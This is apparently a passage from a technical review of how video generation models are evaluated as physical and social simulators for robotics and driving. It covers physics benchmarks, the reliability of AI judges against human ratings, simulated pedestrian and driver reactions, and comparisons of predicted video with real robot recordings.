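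Text descriptions cause another problem, since an apple in a generated video may fall only because the text described the fall (*A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*, 2026). The descriptions in Physics-IQ are supposed to set up the experiment without giving away the result. According to Rädsch and colleagues, however, the official single-image entry for Cosmos 3 used descriptions from PhyT2V, a method in which a language model repeatedly refines the text to make the video more physically realistic. Some of the physical reasoning behind that score may therefore have come from the language model. Kang and colleagues avoided this problem by using no text.

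### Checking the laws directly

A prediction can obey physics and still fail to match a recording. A photograph of a ball in mid-air does not show its speed, so the ball could follow many physically possible paths. Tragoudaras, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems*, demonstrated this problem by comparing pairs of real recordings that showed the same kind of event with slightly different starting conditions. On the Physics-IQ measure of where and when things move, thrown objects overlapped by only 0.010 and colliding objects by 0.021. Physics-IQ adjusts for the variation between two takes of the same set-up, but this does not help a model that has to guess a speed from a still image.

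Their own benchmark, Morpheus, instead checks whether the motion obeys the relevant laws. It contains about 130 filmed experiments with falling balls, springs, pendulums, collisions and other simple systems. A program tracks the objects in each generated video and calculates quantities that should stay constant. For a falling ball with negligible air resistance, one of them is the energy per unit of mass:

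$$\frac{E}{m}=\frac{1}{2}\left(v_x^2+v_y^2\right)+gy$$

Here $v_x$ and $v_y$ are the ball's horizontal and vertical speeds, $y$ is its height and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. As the ball falls, $gy$ shrinks and the speed term grows by the same amount. If a generated ball falls at a steady speed instead, the sum of the two terms shrinks and the score drops. A second score measures how well the path fits the equation of motion.

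A ball hanging motionless in the air would also keep its energy constant, so the program discards videos with too little movement and gives them zero for conservation. It does the same with videos in which objects vanish or multiply. The program discarded more than 45% of the videos from two of the models, PyramidalFlow and LTX-Video, often because nothing moved. Veo 3 and Kling rarely produced still videos but sometimes duplicated objects or made them disappear.

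Real recordings score at least 0.90 for conservation and 0.96 to 0.99 for the equation of motion. The best combined score for any model was 0.66, from Wan 2.1, but it received both the first and the last frame, and a simulator never has the last frame. Cosmos-Predict2 scored 0.59 when it started from several frames, and models that started from one frame scored 0.50. Pendulums and collisions were generally harder than rolling and sliding.

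A simulator can obey physical laws and still make wrong predictions. If it shows a ball rolling off a table at half its real speed, the predicted fall could conserve energy, but the ball would land in the wrong place, and a robot relying on the prediction to catch it would miss. Physics-IQ would penalise this error, but also a misplaced ripple in a glass of water that doesn't affect the robot's task.

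None of these tests shows whether a physical error matters for a particular job. They also don't involve a robot's actions, so a model could do badly on pendulums and still correctly predict whether a gripper will lift a mug, or the reverse. Comparing a model's predictions with recordings of real robots tests more directly whether it can predict the results of a robot's actions.

### Do large models copy too?

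Kang and colleagues' generators had between 22 million and 456 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and learned only from simple shapes. The results may not carry over to large models, which can have 14 billion parameters or more and learn from vast collections of real video. Kang and colleagues also found that more varied training cut the share of abnormal videos from 67% to 10%, which lends some support to this objection.

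Large pretrained models do still get basic mechanics wrong. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, tested six of them with pairs of objects that should move in related ways. For example, two blocks of different mass slide down equally steep ramps made of the same material. Their acceleration is

$$a=g(\sin\theta-\mu\cos\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle of the ramp and $\mu$ measures friction. Mass does not appear in the formula, so the blocks should reach the bottom together. A program can check this without knowing the size of the blocks or the speed of the video. It compares the two arrival times, or the equivalent quantities $F_1$ and $F_2$ in other experiments, using the score

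$$S=1-\frac{|F_1-F_2|}{|F_1|+|F_2|}$$

Arrival times of 1 and 1.5 seconds would give a score of 0.8. Averaged over eight kinds of experiment, Wan 2.2 scored 0.419, Google's Gemini Omni 0.409, Veo 3.1 0.379 and NVIDIA's Cosmos 2.5 0.199. The Wan and Cosmos scores are for the larger version of each model. All the models scored about 0.8 on VBench, a standard test of visual quality. This confirms that good-looking video can contain bad physics, but the VBench scores are too similar to show whether physics and visual quality usually improve together.

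The average also combines very different scores. Gemini Omni scored 0.852 on the sliding blocks, but no model scored above 0.074 on a test in which rolling balls hit blocks and the program checks which block travels farther. Random guesses would be right about half the time, so most of those videos probably failed in a more basic way than sending the wrong block farther.

Thozhiyoor and colleagues conclude that larger networks are not more physically consistent, but their figures are mixed. Wan's score rose from 0.205 with 5 billion parameters to 0.419 with 14 billion, with gains in seven of the eight experiments. Cosmos rose only from 0.148 to 0.199 and got worse in three. Scale may therefore help large models more than it helped Kang and colleagues' generators on out-of-distribution cases. Without knowing the training data, nobody can tell whether the larger Wan learned more general rules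 or just had better coverage of similar cases. For the same reason, the failures don't show that a model copied a training video.

There is also evidence that pretrained models contain more physical information than their videos show. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran three video generators backwards, from a finished video to noise, and recorded their internal activity. They then trained a simple classifier on this activity to tell possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing. For a small version of Wan, the classifier was right 81% of the time on average. The same kind of classifier did no better than chance on the compressed video before it entered the network, so the network's processing had made the difference detectable.

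Esmati and colleagues also used Kang and colleagues' clips of balls falling in a curve. They could recover a ball's starting position almost perfectly from the network's internal activity, and its starting speed with $R^2$ values of 0.88 or higher, where 1 is perfect. This is weaker evidence of physical knowledge because the video itself shows both, and the network could retain them without using a law to predict the rest of the path. Esmati and colleagues caution that their results do not show that the models represent physical laws.

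The evidence for copying is therefore strong for small generators with known training data and indirect for large ones. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that current models learn regularities that correlate with physics but do not enforce physical laws, and leaves open whether training on video can ever be enough for them to do so. A model's internal knowledge of physics helps a robot only if it improves the predicted images or lets engineers detect the bad ones.

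Several projects try to add physical knowledge to generative models. *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) proposes further training with rewards based on automatic checks that the videos obey Newton's laws. *Least-Action-Guided Diffusion for Physical Extrapolation* (2026) proposes guiding a generator with the principle of least action when it works outside its training range.

Another option is to generate several videos and use a separate model to select the most physically plausible one. With this method, Cosmos3-Super's original Physics-IQ score rose from 43.8 to 48.9 for single images and from 59.7 to 63.4 for clips. Such a selector could reject a video in which a mug floats. It would be less useful for predicting whether a gripper will hold the mug or let it slip, because both outcomes are physically possible.

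## Ratings of physical plausibility by people and AI judges

Most benchmarks for video generators don't compare the videos with a known correct outcome. Instead, researchers write prompts, generate videos from them, and have people or AI judges (vision-language models) score whether the physics looks right. Filmed experiments and computed scenes do provide a correct outcome, but someone has to prepare each one, and nobody can do that for every kitchen, street and factory that a simulator might have to predict.

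### From a prompt to a score

*WorldModelBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses 50 clips of real video from each of seven domains: driving, robotics, human activities, industry, nature, games and animation. The first frame of each clip became the starting image, and GPT-4o wrote the instruction by describing what changed in the later frames. People checked all 350 pairs of image and instruction.

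Each generated video can earn up to ten points. Three are for following the instruction. A video gets none if the subject doesn't move, one if it does the wrong thing, two if it starts the task without finishing, and three if it finishes. Five are for physics, one for each law the video doesn't break. Objects must not start moving without a force, change shape or size for no reason, pass through each other, or float, and liquids must flow naturally. The last two points are for picture quality.

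Sixty-five people cast 8,336 complete votes on videos from 14 generators of 2024. Kling had the highest average score, 8.82, and the image-based version of OpenSora had the lowest, 5.83. Averaged across the generators, objects changed shape or size wrongly in 43% of videos and passed through each other in 24%. Most generators did poorly on driving, human activities and robotics, where accurate simulators would be most useful.

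A video also earns a physics point for any law it does not test. A sharp video in which nothing moves would lose only the three instruction points and score 7, which is higher than the average scores of six of the 14 generators.

*Ego2Act* (Irawan, Parlambang and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks video models on household tasks seen through the eyes of the person doing them. In one prompt, a light bulb has to end up inside a closed bin that has a pair of glasses on its lid. In a passing video, a hand would move the glasses, open the lid, put the bulb in, close the lid and put the glasses back. MiniMax H3 instead generated a hand lowering the bulb straight through the closed lid.

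Irawan and colleagues give each step of a task up to three points for completion and up to four for physics, and stop counting at the first failed check. Moving the bulb could earn all three completion points because the bulb ends up in the bin, but it would earn only two for physics. It would earn those two because the bulb stays the same object and moves only when the hand holds it. The video fails the next check, which includes whether solid things stay solid. Under the more lenient WorldModelBench rubric, the video would lose a point for showing something pass through a solid object and perhaps nothing else, so it could score 9 out of 10.

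### Measuring objects and testing several turns

A yes-or-no score for each law doesn't show how large an error is. Older benchmarks such as VideoPhy-2 and VBench-2.0 share this limitation, according to *PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which replaces much of the judging with measurement. Each of its 600 prompt groups describes a scene in two versions, one with text alone and one with a starting image. Running six generators on both versions gave 12 configurations and about 7,200 videos. Of the benchmark's 46 dimensions, 25 concern physics. Programs measure 17 of these, an AI judge scores four, and the other four combine both methods.

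For a collision, one program outlines the objects in each frame and another tracks them in three dimensions. The prompt specifies the ratio of their masses, so the momentum error can be calculated:

$$e=\frac{\lVert p-\hat p\rVert}{\lVert p\rVert}$$

Here $p$ is the total momentum measured in the video and $\hat p$ is the value it should have. A video gets the full five points if the error is below 0.3, and one point if the error is 2 or more. A collision in which a fifth of the momentum disappears would therefore still get full marks.

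Average physics scores ranged from 31 out of 100 for SANA-Video 2.0 with a starting image to 46 for Seedance 2.5 with text alone. Scores were lowest for mechanics and conservation laws, at 19 to 30. Seedance 2.5 scored 92 for following the same text prompts, so a generator can follow a prompt well and still get the physics wrong.

Part of the shortfall may come from the measuring programs. All 12 configurations scored between 1.00 and 1.19 out of 5 for rotation, and between 2.90 and 3.10 for speed and acceleration, although the generators differ widely on other measures. Running real videos through the same programs would show how high a physically correct video can score. Tragoudaras and colleagues did this for Morpheus, but PVBench has no such baseline.

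*WBENCH* (Ying, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a user keeps giving new instructions, which neither WorldModelBench nor PVBench does. It has 289 cases containing 1,058 turns. In one case, a person on a snowy mountain walks forward and jumps, a helicopter appears, and the view switches to its cockpit. Nine generators that take text instructions were tested on every case. Another 11, which take camera movements or key presses, were tested only on the 158 cases about moving through a scene.

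The physics score in WBench has two halves. For the first, an AI judge receives three frames per second and gives 0 to 3 points for natural motion and for sensible causes and effects. In 50 cases it also rates specific phenomena, such as collisions, liquids or footprints in snow. The second half comes from a model trained on about 6,000 videos, each rated by three experts. It assigns probabilities to five verdicts, from "Bad" (1) to "Perfect" (5), and the score is their weighted average:

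$$\hat s=\sum_{c=1}^{5} c\,\tilde p_c$$

A video with a 60% probability of "Good" (4) and a 40% probability of "Fair" (3) would score 3.6.

The combined physics score, rescaled to 100, ranged from 51.5 for Astra, a camera-controlled model, to 71.8 for Wan 2.7. The navigation score, which a program calculates from the camera's estimated path, fell by 33 points between the first turn and the fourth and later turns. This fits the theory that errors build up during a rollout.

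Across the 20 models, WBench's physics score had a correlation of 0.84 with video quality, whereas Motamed and colleagues found no relationship between physical accuracy and realism. Better generators may be better at both physics and visual quality. But WBench relies on AI judges, which may give higher physics scores to videos that look good, while Motamed and colleagues measured physics against real recordings.

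### Do the scores match people's judgements?

People only partly agree with one another. In WorldModelBench, votes on the same pair of videos favoured the same video 70% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. WorldModelBench also reports that 87% of votes agreed to within two points, but that is a wide margin because the average scores of all 14 generators lie within three points of one another. Training raters and averaging their scores improves agreement. On a standard measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect, the three raters in Ego2Act reached 0.86 and the average of ten raters in PVBench reached 0.89.

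To avoid paying people to rate every new generator, Li and colleagues trained a small vision-language model on people's votes. For each prompt, they used the videos of 12 generators for training and those of the other two for testing. The judge's average score for a generator differed from people's by 4.1% on average. This figure may understate the judge's error on new videos, because the comparison covers all 350 prompts and so appears to include videos from its training. Averaging the scores also hides errors on individual videos that cancel out.

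On the test videos, the judge's error rate for physics was 24%, compared with 36% for GPT-4o. People marked violations in only about 18% of cases, so if the error rate counts each law separately, a judge that never reported a violation might have done better.

The judge is especially weak on the law that objects do not move without a cause. People saw violations in 6% to 16% of each generator's videos, while the judge marked them in at most 2%. Li and colleagues also used the judge's scores as a reward to improve a generator. Such training provides little signal for correcting an error that the judge rarely marks.

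The judge also performs poorly on newer videos. When Irawan and colleagues applied it to their household tasks, its scores had a correlation of only 0.16 with people's. It gave MiniMax H3's videos an average of 81 out of 100, compared with 76 for recordings of real people doing the tasks correctly. Both the generators and the type of task were new to the judge, so it is unclear which contributed more to its poor performance.

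PVBench compares an AI judge's scores with measurements made by programs. On properties the programs could measure, the judge gave full marks 73.7% of the time. Its scores had a correlation of 0.14 with people's scores, while the measurements had a correlation of 0.84. Replacing the judge with other vision-language models changed the scores little, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign of robustness, but different judges can miss the same errors.

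AI judges did much better on the four properties that PVBench leaves entirely to them: materials, heat, magnetic and electric effects, and changes such as melting. On these, the correlation between their ratings and people's was between 0.78 and 0.87. A judge may therefore notice that ice is melting strangely but miss a ball moving at the wrong speed.

For object permanence, the principle that things continue to exist while hidden, PVBench's scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with people's scores. That figure comes from 15 videos and is very uncertain, but such a weak correlation would matter because vanishing objects are among the most dangerous errors a simulator can make.

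WBench reports far better agreement. Ying and colleagues had 400 people compare pairs of videos, and the resulting rankings of generators had a correlation of at least 0.94 with the automatic rankings on all ten aspects they checked. However, each ranking contained only four to six generators, and a random order of four would match perfectly one time in 24. Automatic ratings that rank generators as people do can help a company choose one, but they may still be wrong about a single video, which matters to an engineer checking whether a particular rollout is believable.

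The judge that Irawan and colleagues built for Ego2Act ranked the six generators almost exactly as people did, but its overall scores were about 15 points too high and its physics scores about 23 points too high. The WorldModelBench judge also scored 13 of the 14 generators higher than people did. Lenient judges are a particular problem for simulators that already tend to predict success too often, because both errors make a bad action look better.

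### Brief contacts and hidden properties

AI judges usually receive only a sample of a video's frames, so they can miss a grasp that fails in a fraction of a second. WBench samples three frames per second, which gives a 60% chance of showing a gripper's contact with a cup if the contact lasts a fifth of a second. The Ego2Act judge checks physics on 24 evenly spaced frames, so for a 15-second video the chance is about one in three.

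Irawan and colleagues tested this weakness by damaging 30 real recordings of successful tasks. When they cut out 1.5 seconds at the busiest moment, so that objects jumped from one place to another, the judge lowered its physics score in only 7% of cases. When they swapped two neighbouring segments of that length, it lowered the score in 10%. It lowered the score more often, in 55% of cases, when they made objects appear double for two seconds. The judge can request a closer look at part of a video, but it rarely requested one for the damaged part. Giving it more frames would probably help, but it would cost more to run.

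The scoring instructions can also allow small errors. WBench tells its judge that minor flaws are acceptable, and a video with slight overlap between solid objects still gets two of the three points for collisions. This standard is reasonable for a game but too lenient for judging a robot's grasp.

Newer judges are much better at spotting large errors. *Non-penetrating World Models* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them with people on 269 videos, 44 of which showed the camera or a character passing through an obstacle, or the obstacle disappearing. Claude Opus 5.5 found 91% of these violations, GPT-6 Astra 81%, and Qwen3.8-27B, the default judge in PVBench, 59%. About a fifth of the violations Opus 5.5 reported were false, so a person would still have to check them.

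How well judges do also depends on the type of error. *PhysicsLENS* (2026) tested ten vision-language models on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best model scored between 0.56 and 0.84 across seven types of violation. The models averaged only 0.57 at judging whether a video respected a property that the prompt specified but a camera can't show, such as weight. Predicting the answer only from which generator made the video scored 0.68. These judges would be little help in checking such properties in a simulation.

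Having AI judges describe a video before rating it may not solve the problem. In *GTASA* (2026), people had agreed that 49 of 94 videos were invalid, but when leading models described such videos, they tended to omit the inconsistencies and give a coherent account.

### The choice of prompts

Benchmark scores also depend heavily on the choice of prompts. When Li and colleagues selected the 45 prompts on which the commercial generators had done worst, Kling's score from the AI judge fell from 9.08 to 7.87. The benchmark's overall average is therefore a poor measure of how a generator handles the hardest situations.

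Some benchmark design choices leave out dangerous situations. WBench uses instructions that the subject could physically carry out, so it rarely tests what happens when something blocks an action. Only four of its 50 cases with detailed physics scoring involve anything breaking or deforming. PVBench requires the important physical quantities to be visible, which makes them easier to measure but excludes much of what goes wrong out of sight. None of its 25 physical dimensions is specifically about solid objects passing through each other.

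Dai and colleagues tested video generators by sending the camera straight at walls and other obstacles along 100 routes. Because they knew the true layout of each scene, they didn't need a judge to decide whether the camera had hit something. Six generators let the camera pass through the obstacle or made the obstacle disappear on an average of 74% of routes. LingBot-World had ranked second of 20 on WBench's physics score, but its successor, LingBot-World 2.0, failed on 89% of these routes. A delivery robot tested in such a simulator could drive through a closed door and keep going.

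### Plausible videos of the wrong outcome

Even a perfect judge of plausibility would give a top score to a natural-looking video of the wrong outcome. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that most of PVBench has no true outcomes to compare videos with, and they plan to create some with physics engines. Li and colleagues took their starting images from real videos, so they had a real continuation for every prompt, but their rubric doesn't compare the generated video with it.

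Instruction-following points can reward a wrong prediction. If the instruction is to pick up a cup and the robot's actual movements would miss it, an accurate simulator should show the miss. Under the WorldModelBench rubric, that video would get at most two of the three instruction points, while a hallucinated success would get all three. This scoring suits film-makers, who want the generator to follow instructions, but in a simulator it favours optimism bias, and using the score as a training reward could make that bias worse.

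Plausibility tests are still useful because they are easy to run and cover many kinds of scene. WorldModelBench covers 56, from driving to cartoons, without anyone setting up an experiment, and an AI judge can score a new generator without another round of voting. Failing such a test is more informative than passing it. If a light bulb passes through a closed lid, we can tell that the prediction is wrong without a recording of the real event.

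Finding such errors can also help developers fix them. Dai and colleagues found that they could predict from a generator's internal activity whether a movement would run into an obstacle, before the generator made the next part of the video. They trained a small network to detect these collisions in advance and replace the movement with a safe one, such as stopping or sliding along the wall. Across the six generators, violations fell from 74% to 16%.

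## Do simulated people behave like people?

Unlike walls, people react when a robot approaches, and their reactions often determine whether an action was safe. *ReactDrive* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lane change that is safe if the driver alongside slows down but causes a collision if that driver keeps going.

A driving policy trained among simulated pedestrians who always step back may learn that it never has to brake. If the pedestrians ignore traffic instead, the policy may become too cautious and learn to crawl past every bus stop.

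### Psychology experiments as video prompts

*SVBench* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the first benchmark for social reasoning in generated video. It is based on thirty classic psychology experiments, grouped into seven areas: mental states, goals, shared attention, coordination, emotion and helping, social norms, and strategy among several people.

Four AI agents turn each experiment into a test. One works out what the experiment measures and what behaviour to expect. Another writes short scenes that measure the same thing with different people and objects. A third, the critic, removes any wording that describes thoughts or gives away the answer, and makes scenes easier or harder by adding or removing cues such as pointing. The last agent, the vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, judges the finished videos.

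The test of gaze following, for example, goes back to a 1998 experiment by Friesen and Kingstone. People watched a simple drawing of a face whose eyes turned left or right, then responded to a letter that appeared on one side. They were faster when the eyes had turned towards that side, even though they knew the eyes did not predict where the letter would appear. In one of SVBench's versions, a woman's gaze should lead a man to look at a drawer. The generated video instead showed the two making eye contact and talking.

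The judge answers five yes-or-no questions about each video. They cover whether it shows the behaviour under study, follows the prompt, makes social sense, shows cues such as gaze clearly, and looks believable. The score is the average of the answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

$$S=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}D_k$$

The video of the conversation looked believable but failed the other four questions, so it scored 20%. It would have passed a test of visual plausibility alone. A video based on another experiment got full marks. Its prompt described a woman repeatedly failing to reach a pen under a table while a boy watched, but not what the boy did next. In the video, he helped her.

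Human reviewers accepted 87% of the finished prompts as valid and neutral, compared with 67% of prompts written without the pipeline's first step. Some prompts may still reveal too much of the expected behaviour. In the team's example of a corrected prompt, a woman notices a man stretching for a book and walks towards the shelf, which leaves the generator little to infer.

Only 15 of the 30 experiments fit into a five-to-ten-second clip. Peng and colleagues wrote nine prompts for each and tested eight generators. The table gives the overall scores and the scores for five of the 15 tasks, in per cent.

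| Generator | Overall | Following a pointing finger | Comforting someone | Helping someone reach a goal | Following a gaze | Personal space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 Pro | 79.6 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 65.0 |
| Veo 3.1 | 72.4 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 48.9 | 68.9 | 45.0 |
| Hailuo 02 | 56.4 | 75.0 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 44.4 | 47.5 |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo | 52.2 | 67.5 | 76.0 | 55.6 | 33.3 | 47.5 |
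| Wan 2.2 | 48.3 | 71.1 | 66.7 | 35.6 | 28.9 | 22.2 |
| LongCat-Video | 39.2 | 57.1 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 44.4 | 25.0 |
| HunyuanVideo | 30.8 | 30.0 | 24.0 | 31.1 | 35.6 | 25.0 |
| LTX-1.0 | 27.6 | 22.9 | 20.0 | 24.4 | 28.9 | 35.0 |

The two leading models were good at comforting, pointing and choosing the right tool for a goal, where both scored 85%. Their low scores for personal space matter more for robotics, because a robot that learns from people who stand at odd distances may pass real people too closely. The percentages also make the models look better than they are, because a video that misses the behaviour under study and makes no social sense can still score 60%.

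Peng and colleagues conclude that even the strongest models fail systematically at reasoning about beliefs, using subtle cues and coordinating several people, but their main results only partly support this. In the Sally-Anne task, the classic test of false belief, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Sally should look in the basket when she returns. The main results include no scores for this task or the other four about mental states, because they need longer videos. For the same reason, there are no scores for the experiment on how people avoid each other in a crowd, which is probably the closest of the thirty to a delivery robot's daily work.

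The results for subtle cues are mixed. Hailuo's score fell from 62.6% on the easy prompts to 49.8% on the hard ones, which contain fewer cues, but Sora's rose from 73.8% to 79.4% and Veo's from 66.6% to 75.8%. Peng and colleagues suggest that extra cues gave the stronger models more to fit into a short clip. If so, the "hard" prompts were not harder for those models. The coordination scores are uneven but hardly amount to systematic failure. Sora scored 94.3% for taking turns and 77.8% for following a leader, and Veo scored 85.7% and 64.4%.

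Ten people, some of them from the project, rated 160 of the videos to check the judge's scores. Their ratings followed a similar pattern across models, though the paper gives no coefficient of agreement. People were stricter than the judge about whether a video showed the right behaviour and made social sense, so the table's scores on these two questions, which matter most here, are probably too high.

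### Stereotypes

A simulator sometimes has to show people doing unusual things, such as a passenger getting out to direct traffic. *BRITE* (Tilak, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether video generators can show unusual scenes when prompted to. One of its four categories, "social inversion", has 25 prompts that reverse familiar roles or customs, for example by having a patient diagnose a doctor. Two people answered yes-or-no questions about each video.

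Runway Gen-4.5 scored 0.89 on these prompts, Sora 2 0.87, Veo 3.1 0.83, Qwen 3 Max 0.75 and PixVerse 5.5 0.60. Their average of 0.79 was the highest of the four categories, ahead of prompts that break the rules of biology (0.75), physics (0.73) or time (0.65). Runway's lead may be partly an artefact, since its model produces no sound and its score therefore leaves out the audio questions, on which the others did relatively badly.

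Videos also earn credit for showing the right people in the right place. Across all four categories, the models averaged 0.90 for subjects and 0.94 for settings, but only 0.59 for actions. A video with a doctor, a patient and a clinic could earn much of its score even if the doctor did the diagnosing. On the social prompts, each model scored higher on subjects than on actions in seven to ten of its 25 videos.

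A video model that follows an instruction to break a stereotype may still produce stereotypes when it gets no such instruction. *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models* (2025) found that Sora often linked men and women with stereotypical professions and behaviours. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) found that Sora's videos linked race and gender with occupations and awards, and human raters confirmed these links in a smaller set of more detailed videos.

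These studies mostly concern who appears in a video. No comparable studies seem to measure whether simulated people's reactions are skewed by age, gender or culture. If, for example, a simulator's older pedestrians cross as fast as its younger ones, a car tested in it may not wait long enough for real older people.

### How other drivers react

*CausalDrive* (Yan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often simulated drivers slowed down to let in a car that was forcing its way into traffic. They did so 12.5% of the time in Vista, an openly available driving simulator, and 82% of the time in the paper's own simulator, also called CausalDrive, when the text prompt was "Polite".

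This measure treats yielding as the correct reaction and gives no yielding rate for real drivers. It counts the remaining 87.5% and 18% as "false collisions", although real drivers don't always yield. A simulator in which everyone always gave way would get a perfect score, but a car trained in it would learn to push in.

A comparison with real traffic is more informative. *Making the World React Realistically* (Hu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) replayed 288 difficult traffic situations in several simulators and compared the other cars' reactions with the original recordings. It measured how close a collision was when a reaction began, how hard the car then braked or accelerated, and its relative speed at the end. For each measure, it calculated the overlap between the simulated and real distributions, which is 1 if they are identical.

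In a simulator called World Engine, the overlap between simulated and recorded reactions was 0.95 for when they began but only 0.58 for how strong they were. The simulated cars' braking typically reached 4.7 metres per second squared, compared with 2.3 in the recordings. Braking steadily at those rates, a car travelling at 50 km/h would stop in about 21 metres in the simulator and 42 metres in reality, so a dangerously late cut-in could look safe. Cars in another simulator, RealEngine, braked in 73% of interactions, compared with 46% in reality, and covered 27% less distance.

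Hu and colleagues' own simulator reached an overlap of 0.87 for the strength of reactions. However, they had trained it to match the same three measures, so the result is weaker evidence that it is realistic in general. Its cars also collided at a rate of 9.7%, compared with 3.5% in the recordings.

Drivers communicate as well as react, but many simulators leave out their signals because they render a car's lights in fixed colours. When Hu and colleagues added working brake lights and indicators, the path of the car under test shifted by more than ten centimetres in 24% of the situations.

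Other studies use human raters to judge the reactions. *BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo et al., 2026) collected 375 comparisons between its simulator and a version of NVIDIA's OmniDreams. Raters noted a missing reaction in 19% of comparisons for OmniDreams and 11% for BirdDreams, unnatural driving in 24% and 6%, and impossible motion in 27% and 9%. Raters listed faults only in the video they liked less, so the real rates may be higher.

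High picture quality doesn't guarantee that simulated road users react realistically. ReactDrive contains a component that predicts how other road users will move. Removing it slightly improved a standard score for picture quality but increased the error in other road users' paths by about a tenth.

### People on foot and near robots

All these driving studies concentrate on vehicles. The detailed measurements of pedestrians come from CARLA, a conventional driving simulator in which a program controls each person. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) lists ten behaviours documented in field and laboratory studies, such as hesitating at the kerb, accepting smaller gaps in traffic after a long wait, and sometimes starting to cross and then retreating. It reports that CARLA's standard pedestrians show three of the ten.

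*Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) also found flaws in how these pedestrians behaved. Their probability of yielding to a car never reached 40% and had no coherent relation to their own motion.

Wang, Ebel and their co-authors used reinforcement learning to train a replacement. Their simulated pedestrian notices only the two nearest cars in each lane, misjudges distances somewhat, and takes about a third of a second to change its movement. It gets 40 points for reaching the other side, loses 120 if a car hits it, and loses small amounts for waiting and running. With these limits and rewards, it reproduced the general trend of all ten behaviours, although nobody had programmed a rule for when to cross.

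There seems to be no equivalent check for pedestrians in video simulators, let alone for people around robots at home or at work. Choromanski and colleagues' robot tests include a scene with a human hand, but they examine the robot's actions, not the person's response. *HelloWorld* (2026) tests whether generated characters wave or greet the viewer at the right moment. Its prompts specify the action, so it does not test whether a character would jump back from a swinging robot arm without being told to.

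The ten crossing behaviours would be a good place to start. Researchers could generate many videos of the same crossing with different gaps in the traffic, then check whether more people cross when the gap is longer.

### When several reactions are reasonable

Social scenes have no single correct outcome, unlike the fall of a dropped plate. A driver cut off by another car may brake, swerve or sound the horn. Peng and colleagues accept this, so SVBench's judge checks whether behaviour is sensible instead of comparing videos with a reference. Seo and colleagues ran BirdDreams several times with the same opening image and the same car actions. Some runs ended in a crash and others didn't, and both outcomes can be realistic.

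Recordings can't show whether simulated people react realistically when the car does something different, because they show only how people reacted to what the car actually did. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) avoids this problem by looking only about a second ahead. Drivers need about that long to react, so it assumes that everyone else carries on as before. A second is too short to test most lane changes or crossings.

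A better approach is to ask whether a simulator produces each reaction about as often as it happens in reality. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a competition for simulated road users, works this way. As *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) explains, each entry simulates 32 futures for a recorded scene. The scoring program estimates from them how probable the recorded outcome $x$ was, and the penalty is

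$$-\log \hat p(x)$$

Suppose that 30% of pedestrians at a certain crossing wait for an approaching car. A simulator in which 30% wait would have an average penalty of 0.61, while one in which 90% wait would do much worse, at 1.64. This comparison doesn't require any individual reaction to be the right one.

The competition scores paths on a map, so applying its method to video would first require a program to extract everyone's position. It covers some dangers, including time to collision, only for vehicles, according to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025). A high score also doesn't rule out errors in the simulated traffic. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the model with the highest realism score, 0.755, had a worse collision rate than one that scored 0.725.

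A simulator that matches recordings of people also matches the habits of the place where they were recorded. One accurate for a city where drivers stop at every crossing could be dangerously wrong for a city where they don't. Developers can adjust for this if they have local data. When Wang, Ebel and their co-authors moved their simulated pedestrian into traffic where drivers yielded more often, it crossed more directly, and further training there improved the fit.

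Safety tests do not always need to show behaviours as often as they occur on real roads. If one driver in a thousand refuses to let other cars in, a faithful simulator will rarely show that driver, but a tester still needs to know what happens when the car meets one. CausalDrive can generate a polite or an aggressive response to the same manoeuvre, depending on the text prompt. A tester can run both and check that the car stays safe, without deciding which response is more typical.

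## Predicted outcomes compared with what real robots did

It is easier to check what a robot does to a piece of fruit than how a pedestrian reacts to a car. Researchers can record a robot's commands and what happened next, give a simulator the first image and the same commands, and compare the predicted video with the recording. If the recordings include failed attempts, the comparison can reveal hallucinated successes, where the simulator shows the robot succeeding in an attempt that actually failed.

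### Replaying a robot's commands

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven simulators against 335 recordings, almost ten hours in all. The recordings show human hands and two kinds of two-armed robot, the AgiBot G2 and the YAM. The tasks are picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring coloured water, and opening and closing drawers.

In 275 of the recordings, a person operated the robot remotely or did the task by hand. Each lasts about two minutes and contains a series of attempts. About 40% of the attempts fail, for example when a gripper closes without grasping anything or a towel slides off the rack. The remaining 60 recordings are shorter and show a policy controlling the G2. In every case the simulator replays the recorded commands open loop.

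Duan and colleagues score the predictions in four ways. The most important for safety is physical state correctness, which concerns outcomes. An AI judge, GPT-5.5, looks at the real image at the end of each attempt and writes short statements about it, such as "The banana is on the table." It then checks whether each statement holds in the predicted image:

$$S_{\text{phys}}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{J_n}\sum_{j=1}^{J_n}y_{n,j}$$

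Here $N$ is the number of attempts, $J_n$ is the number of statements about attempt $n$, and $y_{n,j}$ is 1 if statement $j$ is true and 0 otherwise. An attempt with two of three fruits in the right place scores 67.

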